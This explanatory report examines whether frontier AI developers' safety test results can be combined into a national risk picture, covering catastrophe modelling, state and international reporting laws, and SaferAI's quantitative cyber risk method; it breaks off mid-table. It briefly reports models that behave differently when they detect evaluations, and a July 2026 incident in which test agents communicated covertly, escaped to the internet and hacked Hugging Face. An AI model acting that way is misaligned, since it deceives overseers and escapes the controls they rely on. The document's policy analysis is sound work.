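# Can Developers' Own Safety Tests of Frontier AI Be Combined into a Credible National Risk Picture?

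## Basic terms of model testing and catastrophe modelling

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Before releasing a new model, the developer usually tests it for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. It then publishes or files the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Several governments now expect this kind of assessment, but their rules mostly leave the method open (Jackson, Raman et al., *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

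Suppose four frontier developers each release a model in the same year and report that it passed its safety tests. A government official must use the four reports to give ministers a national risk picture, which is an account of how likely serious AI-related harms are, how large they could be, and how uncertain both estimates are. The reports are not enough for this, because "passed" can mean quite different things and a test of a model provides no information about the people who might misuse it or the places they might attack. Insurers had a related problem with hurricanes, and the computer models they adopted for it provide some useful terms.

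### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can stop it from doing.

Cybench is a well-known example from computer security. It consists of 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. Each exercise's difficulty rating is the time the fastest human team took to solve it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 solved about 60% the following year. The score is easy to reproduce but only loosely linked to real attacks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges that such exercises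 capture only limited aspects of real cyber threats.

Biology tests can come closer to the harm itself, at greater cost. In one design the Forum describes, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The comparison measures uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach from using an AI model. If 10 out of 100 people succeed without the model and 16 out of 100 succeed with it (invented figures), the measured uplift is six percentage points. With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce the same gap.

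Every such result depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. A model with internet access may pass a test that it fails without it. Some developers also keep versions of their models that seldom refuse requests, so that a low score reflects a lack of ability rather than a refusal. The effort needed depends on what a real attacker could do, which changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users often find better techniques in the months after a release, and suggests treating a result as valid for a limited time.

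Both examples measure capability. Evaluations of tendency test how a model behaves when nobody is trying to make it cause harm, for instance whether it deceives its user or works around a restriction to finish a task. In evaluations of safeguards, testers attack the measures that make a model harder to misuse or that limit the damage it can do, such as trained refusals and filters on dangerous requests.

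One developer's "pass" may mean that its model lacks a dangerous ability, while another's may mean that the model has the ability but testers could not get past its safeguards. If attackers later get past those safeguards, only the second result becomes invalid. A third developer may have shown only that its new model scores below an older one it had already judged safe, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a common kind of assessment.

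Some models can now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert review. This is a further weakness of tests of tendency, because good behaviour in a test is then less reliable evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### From a test result to a risk

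ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts that definition and treats the analysis of likelihood and consequences as a separate stage, with test results as one input. A high score on Cybench is neither a probability nor a severity, so someone who wants to derive a risk from it must also estimate how many people would attempt the harm, how often they would try, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do.

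Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, build their models of cyberattacks from these four factors. In its simplest form the calculation is a product:

*Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attempt*

In an invented example without useful AI, 200 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs its victim $500,000. That gives 2,000 attempts, 40 successes and an expected harm of $20 million a year. With useful AI, newcomers raise the number of groups to 250, each group makes 12 attempts a year, 3% of attempts succeed, and each success costs its victim $600,000. Expected harm rises to $54 million a year, 2.7 times the original total, although no single factor grew by more than half.

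A capability test is most informative about an attack's chance of success. It may also hint at the other factors, since an easier attack could tempt more people to try, but that inference needs evidence about criminals as well as models. Leaving out the other factors could make a risk estimate misleading. When Murray and colleagues applied their method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, all four factors contributed to the increase in risk, and no single factor contributed most in every case. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, so their results support examining all four factors but do not reliably measure any of them.

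An attack usually has several steps, which complicates the formula. In these models, the attacker must succeed at every step. If each of five steps has a 60% chance of success, the overall chance is about 8%; at 70%, it is about 17%. Modest help at each step can therefore double the overall chance of success.

Multiplying four averages gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently. If the most skilled groups also pick the richest targets, the simple product is too low. Researchers handle this by drawing many random combinations of values and averaging the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure in full. Many of the values come from expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining and combining specialists' numerical judgements, which is unrelated to model elicitation.

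Even a correct average can mislead a government. Forty small frauds a year can cost $20 million in total. A disaster that costs $20 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year also has an expected cost of $20 million a year. Police and insurance can handle the frauds, but the disaster calls for emergency planning. A national risk picture has to distinguish between the two, as catastrophe models do.

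### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates losses from rare disasters by combining hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Insurers began using such models seriously after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. Until then they had estimated hurricane losses from past claims, a method that works for car accidents but works badly for rare events. Modellers projected that Andrew could cost insurers as much as $13 billion. Insurers who relied on their own past claims did not believe the projection, but the final cost was $15.5 billion. This account comes from a primer for supervisors attached to *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 13, 2025, Minutes* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the insurance supervisors of the US states.

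*What is a catastrophe model?*, by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, adds that Hurricane Andrew bankrupted 11 insurers while the costlier Hurricane Katrina of 2005 bankrupted none, and attributes the difference to catastrophe models. The models probably helped, but insurers had also raised prices and dropped customers after Andrew, so the models cannot account for the whole difference.

The primer divides a catastrophe model into four parts. An example with one simulated storm and one house in Florida shows how the parts fit together. The figures are again invented.

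- Hazard: the model holds a catalogue of thousands of plausible storms, each with a path, a strength and a yearly probability. This storm brings a peak gust of 130 miles an hour to the house.
- Exposure: this is whatever a disaster could damage. Exposure data record where each item is, what it is worth and what kind of construction it has. Here the entry is a timber house worth $400,000.
- Vulnerability: an equation converts the gust into the average share of value that such a house would lose, say 10%, or $40,000. Neighbouring houses can fare very differently in the same wind, so models also put a spread around this average, as Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* explains.
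- Financial loss: the owner's policy has a deductible of $8,000, so the insurer pays $32,000.

The computer repeats this for every insured building and every storm, and groups the storms into, say, 10,000 simulated years. The average loss over all those years is the average annual loss, which corresponds to the expected yearly harm in the four-factor formula. Sorting the years from worst to mildest also gives the exceedance probability, which is the chance that losses in a year will be greater than a given amount. The four-factor formula does not provide this probability. Plotting it for every amount produces a curve.

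An insurer with an average annual loss of $150 million might have a 10% chance of losing more than $300 million in a year, a 1% chance of losing more than $2 billion, and a 0.2% chance of losing more than $6 billion. The 1% point on its curve, $2 billion, is the "1-in-100-year loss". Losses exceeded that amount in about 100 of the 10,000 simulated years.

A 1-in-100-year loss could occur in two consecutive years, or not for several centuries, as NAIC stresses, though people often take the phrase to mean that such a loss happens once a century. If the yearly chance stays the same and each year is independent, the probability of at least one over 30 years is about 26%. The $2 billion figure is the amount that losses exceed in the worst 1% of years, sometimes by a great deal, so it is not the worst case.

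A curve may count either the largest single event in each year or the sum of all events, so readers need to know which. Neither version is a forecast. According to Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025), the models simulate tens or hundreds of thousands of plausible events and do not predict which will happen.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Some AI quantities fit this scheme fairly well, and others have no proper place in it.

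| Part of a catastrophe model | Closest AI quantity | How well it corresponds |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Number of actors, attempts per year, and the capability that AI gives them | Partly: evaluations cover only capability, and attackers adapt |
| Exposure | The hospitals, power grids, companies and people that an attacker could reach | Poorly: tests of a model do not supply these data |
| Vulnerability | Chance that an attempt succeeds against a given defence | Partly: many tests use isolated tasks |
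| Financial loss | Damage per successful attempt | Fairly well for cybercrime, poorly for mass deaths or loss of control over AI |
| No matching part | A model's own tendency to misbehave | Not at all: wind does not change when someone measures it |

Safeguards are also hard to classify in the terms of catastrophe modelling. A catastrophe model counts storm shutters and stronger roofs under vulnerability, and each installation protects one house. A safeguard on an AI model hinders the attacker rather than protecting a particular target, and a single method of getting past it may work for every attacker who learns of it.

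Insurers already use catastrophe models for cyberattacks and terrorism, so the involvement of human attackers does not rule out modelling, but these models are a less encouraging precedent than those for hurricanes. An earlier draft of the primer, NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), reports considerable inconsistency in how vendors quantify cyber risk, which has no geographical boundaries. There is so little historical data on terrorism that experts must rely on judgement, and they often use "what-if" scenarios instead of probabilities.

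AI also changes much faster than the climate, which shifts over decades. Scores on Cybench rose almost fivefold in little more than a year, so a 1-in-100-year loss calculated for this year's AI models may be badly out of date by next year. Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic problem. The classical methods of nuclear and aerospace engineering assume that experts can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI in open-ended use.

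### What makes a national risk picture credible

It would therefore be unreasonable to demand an exact figure from the official with the four reports. A wide range can be more credible than a precise number. Here, "credible" means that a national risk picture meets four conditions.

- Its inputs are comparable. If two developers both report 40% on a biology test, the figures should reflect the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, or the official should know how to adjust for the differences.
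- Its biases are known. Weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is, and a developer that wants to release the model has little reason to mind. An official who knows which way an error probably runs, and roughly how far, can allow for it.
- It states its uncertainty. Evaluation principles on the website of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ask evaluators to set out their justifications and uncertainties whenever they use results to support claims about the real world. The same should hold for the total that a government builds from those results.
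- There is some way of finding it wrong. After Katrina, flooding turned out to have caused more loss than wind, and modellers began to include such secondary effects, according to NAIC's *Catastrophe Models (Property)*. An estimate that no observation could count against gives nobody a reason to revise it. A quiet year is little help here, because a disaster with a 1% yearly chance stays away in 99 years out of 100 on average. The number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed are easier to check.

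## What developers report and which governments receive it

As of December 2026, California requires the largest frontier developers to publish and file assessments of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from January 2027, and the European Union collects its own model reports. The British and US federal governments mostly rely on developers to volunteer their models for testing.

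### California's SB 53

In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It has applied since 1 January 2026 and is the only one of the three state laws now in force.

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not a risk assessment. A start-up can therefore release a model as powerful as a large developer's without having to explain how it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

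The central term in the law is "catastrophic risk". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, shortens the definition at one point to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute also counts serious injuries. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All the harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of these things:

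- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out much of what a national risk picture needs. Thirty attacks that cost $100 million each would cost the country $3 billion, yet none would reach the threshold. The condition about human oversight may matter even more. If a criminal gang directs a model through every stage of an attack on a power grid, a human is overseeing the model's conduct, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition however much damage it does. Murray and colleagues built their risk models around attacks of this kind, in which people use AI as a tool. Several developers assess such attacks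 anyway, but SB 53 does not require them to.

#### Published frameworks and model reports

Each large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, the precautions it then takes, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

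Each developer chooses its own thresholds. One company might set its biology threshold at a model that gives a novice enough help to make a known pathogen, and another at a model that gives an expert enough help to make a pathogen more dangerous. If both report that no model has crossed the threshold, both have complied with the law but made quite different claims.

When a large frontier developer releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one, it must also publish a "transparency report". This summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information is enough, so for companies that already published system cards, the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. The developer may publish the report on the day it releases the model, so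 an official who relies on the report may learn of a danger only when the public can already use the model.

#### Confidential summaries of internal risk

Developers often use a model internally for months before they release it, and some models never reach the public. Under a separate SB 53 requirement, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. Cal OES's web page for the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the secure portal for these filings. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

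An incident in July 2026 illustrates why a national risk picture should include developers' internal models. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that the agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

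SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. A serious near miss can easily fall outside all four kinds of incident the law defines. Three involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

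#### Redactions, penalties and sharing

SB 53 lets a developer remove parts of its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state. Details of elicitation, which an official needs to compare two companies' scores, could plausibly count as trade secrets.

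The state's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any developer classed as "large". An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A developer that runs a weak test and reports it honestly breaks no rule, unless it promised a stronger test in its own framework.

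SB 53 allows Cal OES and the attorney general to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the federal government. It does not expressly allow them to share the summaries of internal risk, which would be more useful for a national picture because they concern harm that has not yet happened.

#### What the yearly reports will contain

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The report does not have to cover the risk assessments, whether published or confidential. Because Cal OES must remove the developers' names, readers will be unable to check whether the companies that reported low risk also had few incidents. A second yearly report, from the attorney general, covers whistleblowers' reports.

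Combining the assessments would be difficult in any case, because California has not prescribed a common method. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. There is a reasonable case for this choice. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and adds that California still needs stronger evaluation and incident reporting. A flexible law may well produce better tests at each company, but it also gives officials less reason to think that any two results are comparable.

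California may yet become more prescriptive. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents and notes that it revives parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Those standards could include common tests, but for now each developer chooses its own.

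### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed a final version in March 2026 that moved it closer to SB 53 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, 2026). The two laws now share thresholds for computing power and revenue and a core definition of catastrophic risk. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Singer consider the remaining differences minor but meaningful.

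Several of those differences would help in combining the filings. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. Large frontier developers must send this office summaries of internal risk, again every three months or on another schedule, but here the office must agree to that schedule. The office may share the summaries and incident reports with other governments. It can also make rules, including new reporting requirements, and it charges the developers for its running costs.

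From January 2028 the office must produce a yearly report containing anonymised information about incidents and any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use that clause to publish a combined account of the risk assessments, or it could satisfy it with a few paragraphs. Like Cal OES, the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

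Narayan proposes that New York send its confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would save officials from collecting the same kind of summary state by state, but the summaries would still be based on different methods.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. An audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but the law does not require the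 auditor to judge whether the company's risk estimate is correct.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, also requires developers to provide their public risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Results from every company could then be gathered automatically into one table, though those listed under "biology" might still come from different tests. Under the same version, the state's emergency management agency receives the summaries of internal risk. From 2029, the agency must write a yearly report that, like New York's, covers aggregated incidents and whatever else it considers relevant.

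Both newer laws require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and both allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All three states can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. New York would then still receive copies of the reports, but SB 53 does not guarantee California any, so California's yearly report could contain less information.

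President Trump's December 2025 executive order threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The order led several states to withdraw or narrow their laws, but it did not stop these three laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. The Center thinks the three may become a de facto national standard, since many frontier developers are likely to follow the strictest common rules everywhere. A shared disclosure standard would be useful, but developers could still measure risks differently.

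### The European Union, Britain and the US federal government

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models.

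A developer that follows this chapter gives the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The AI Office normally receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, while the public may see only a summary. The chapter also requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk. None of the three state laws expressly requires these two quantities, which together make up the usual definition of risk. However, the developer may give the estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or a description in words, so an official cannot add one company's "moderate" to another company's 2%.

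*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the European rules have a lower computing threshold than the American laws and extend to large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure. An analyst could not simply merge a European model report with a Californian one, because the two may assess different harms.

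Britain has no comparable filing requirement. Its AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' agreement, often before release, which gives it access to the models themselves as well as documents about them.

The US federal government took a similar route in June 2026, when an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government early access to their models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) puts the period at up to 30 days before release. CSIS reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

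It is unclear how voluntary this is in practice. On 12 June the government used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the Lawfare analysis argues that the result is in effect a licensing system. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may find it hard to refuse a request for access. Outsiders cannot easily judge what the government does with the results, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

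| Regime and start date | Who files | What they provide | When | Who sees it | Is the method fixed? | Must anyone combine it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: January 2026 | Large frontier developers; smaller ones file incidents and basic facts | Frameworks, model reports, internal-risk summaries, incidents | At release; every three months or on another schedule; incidents within 15 days | Public: frameworks and model reports. Cal OES: the rest | No | Incidents only, yearly from 2027 |
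| New York: January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Public, and an office that may share filings with other governments | No, but the office can make rules | Incidents, yearly from 2028; other material if the office finds it relevant |
| Illinois: January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus a compliance audit | As in New York; audit yearly | Public, emergency management agency and attorney general | No, only a machine-readable format | Incidents, yearly from 2029; other material if the agency finds it relevant |
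| EU Code: duties under the AI Act since August 2025 | Developers that sign | Frameworks, model reports, incidents | By market release; incident deadlines depend on severity | AI Office; the public may see summaries | Partly: general requirements, but no common scale | No |
| Britain: voluntary | Developers that agree | Access to models | Often before release | AI Security Institute | The institute chooses its own tests | No |
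| US federal framework: June 2026, voluntary | Developers that take part | Access to models | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government | Not known publicly | No publicly known duty |

### What the federal bills would change

Congress could bring much of this material into one place. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft that would turn the three states' approach into federal law. The draft would also require independent third-party assessments, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

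Three later proposals go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Whether the regulator received comparable results would probably depend on the evaluations it set up itself.
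- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The regulator would therefore have to see evidence before the release, whereas SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the same day.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could presumably watch how a company conducts its tests, which a summary cannot show. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

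None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the state filings would probably continue alongside the federal ones. A federal regulator would at least give the official one place to look. To produce a national risk picture, the regulator would also need instructions to combine what it collected and a way to make the results comparable.

### Whether any body has both the duty and the data

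No government body currently has both developers' confidential risk filings and a duty to combine them into a national risk picture. In the United States, Cal OES has the broadest set of confidential filings, because every large frontier developer must send it summaries of the risks from using its own models internally. However, Cal OES is only required to aggregate incident reports, and it is a state emergency agency with no national responsibility. New York's office will have wider powers, but it has not yet begun to receive filings.

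The AI Office probably holds the fullest reports, since it can see what developers redact for everyone else. It has no duty to combine them into an overall risk estimate, and an estimate for the whole Union would not show how much of the risk each of its 27 member countries faces. CAISI and the British institute can run the same test on several companies' models, which makes their results easier to compare than the companies' own. Their access depends on the companies' continued cooperation, and neither has a publicly known duty to estimate its country's overall risk.

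All of these bodies would also need evidence about attackers and targets, which model reports lack. Police forces, intelligence agencies and the operators of hospitals and power grids hold most of it. To produce a national risk picture, a government would have to give one body the right to see both this evidence and the developers' confidential filings, and make that body responsible for the picture. In the United States, the first report that could provide even part of such a picture under existing law is New York's, due in 2028.

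## The case for a single quantitative risk model

Even if a government gave one body both the developers' filings and the evidence about attackers and targets, its analysts would still need a way to estimate how much harm a test score implies. The research organisation SaferAI proposes a quantitative risk model that traces a chain of causes from what an AI system can do to the damage that follows, with a probability or a quantity for every link. In principle, the analysts could then put every developer's test results through the same calculation.

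SaferAI sets out the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray and colleagues' December 2025 study applies it to cyberattacks.

### Why put numbers on the risk

Murray and colleagues object that the capability thresholds in developers' frameworks do not measure the risk itself. A developer therefore cannot say how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the reduction is enough.

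Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Two experts may agree that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware attacks while one expects 20% more and the other expects ten times as many. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also points out that vague claims are hard to prove wrong. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and the next year's losses barely change, they know they have to review their model.

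In the cyber study, for example, nine cybersecurity experts disagreed about whether better AI would bring more gangs into ransomware. Some thought newcomers must first win acceptance from an established ransomware supplier, so technical skill was not the main obstacle. One supplier, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to do without a supplier by using old ransomware code that anyone can download. Police evidence about how gangs recruit might settle the disagreement, but another hacking test would not.

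Quantitative risk estimates would let governments set limits on harm instead of capability. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A similar rule for AI might cap the additional damage that analysts expect a model to cause each year. It would account for how well hospitals and companies can defend themselves, which a limit on capability does not.

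Even before anyone estimates a number, drawing the causal chain helps analysts see which abilities are dangerous in combination and which single step would stop an attack if defenders blocked it. The numbers matter most when a government has to choose between measures, because a diagram alone cannot show whether $10 million would do more good spent on hospital backups or on tests of AI safeguards.

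### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

SaferAI's method has six steps. One scenario from the cyber study, a ransomware attack on a medium-sized company, shows how they work.

#### Scenarios and causal chains (steps 1 and 2)

The researchers described each possible attack by its attacker, target and method. They favoured attacks that had happened often, and dropped those that were unrealistic, that closely resembled another attack, or that AI would hardly make easier. This left nine scenarios.

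In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten professionals with resources of about $1 million attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in software that the company exposes to the internet. It steals the company's data, encrypts its files, and demands money both to unlock the files and to keep the data private.

To build the causal chain, the researchers start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or moving from one machine to another. They keep a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack, which leaves 11 in the ransomware scenario. They treat two of these, scouting for targets and obtaining tools, as certain to succeed, so the gang can fail at any of the remaining nine.

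At some steps the attacker has a choice of techniques. If two independent techniques work 50% and 40% of the time, and either is enough, the step succeeds 70% of the time (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4). If the attacker needs both to work, the step succeeds 20% of the time.

#### The risk without AI (step 3)

The researchers next estimate a baseline, the yearly harm from attackers who get no useful help from AI. They draw on police reports, court cases and industry surveys, and one outside expert reviews each scenario.

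The data are thin, so they have to make many assumptions. They start from about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from a supplier, and assume that 200 of these are gangs of about ten people. They estimate that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about nine gangs, which they round to ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

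The number of attempts per year is estimated in three ways. The gang's working hours suggest 150, past successes suggest 350, and the income a gang needs to stay together suggests 400. The final estimate is 200, because the first calculation is considered the most reliable.

Multiplying the chances of success at the nine steps gives 6.4% for the whole attack. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and, on average, $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. With the total damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

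*10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year*

This figure is worldwide, so a government would have to work out its own country's share, which depends on how many such companies the country has and how well they defend themselves.

#### Benchmark scores as indicators (step 4)

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers need indicators, measurements that should rise or fall with the risk. They considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because the questions were multiple-choice or another AI model marked the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench. In BountyBench, an AI system must detect, exploit or repair real software flaws that companies had paid people for finding.

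The researchers convert each score into the hardest task the AI system can solve. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of 37 Cybench tasks, or about 20. The researchers assumed it would have failed the tasks it did not attempt, so they treated the 20th task in the online version's list of 42, ordered by difficulty, as the hardest it could solve. The nearest easier task included in their questions takes the fastest human team 43 minutes.

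BountyBench was harder to convert. The best system the researchers knew of, from OpenAI, had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks, starting from the easiest, they could include before the sum of the ranks passed 113. They could include 14, with a total of 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This is a crude substitute for its real performance, because it had failed most of those 14 tasks and solved three much harder ones.

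The researchers also had to tie each factor to one of two benchmarks, even where neither fitted. They linked ransom negotiation to Cybench because some of its tasks involve encryption, but they acknowledge that Cybench results are weak evidence of how well an AI system bargains.

#### Expert judgement (step 5)

There are no data on how the number of gangs or their success rate varies with a given benchmark score, so the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate this, and nine accepted. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method in which they answered separately, discussed one another's reasoning in an online workshop, and then answered separately again. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their percentage confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

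This takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario has ten factors that AI might change, and the experts judged each at five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 sets of estimates per round. A full study takes weeks or months.

The human experts therefore judged only this scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions as simulated experts in five roles, including a malware analyst and a network defense specialist. The simulated experts also judged the ransomware scenario so that the researchers could compare their answers with the human experts' answers. One human expert then checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

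#### Combining the estimates (step 6)

The researchers put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. The benchmark scores are at the top, and changing one changes the probabilities and quantities below it, which determine the loss.

A computer then fits a curve to each expert's range of plausible values. For probabilities, the researchers use a beta distribution, whose values stay between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they use a PERT distribution, which is defined by a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6. If the lowest value is 1, the most likely is 10 and the highest is 40, the average is 13.5 gangs, so a long upper tail can pull the average well above an expert's best guess.

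A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the loss. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a range of possible values for the expected yearly loss, some much more likely than others.

The table below multiplies the most likely values, without the simulation. The right-hand column uses the simulated experts' estimates for the best AI systems of October 2025.

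| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 |
| Gaining access | 60% | 66% |
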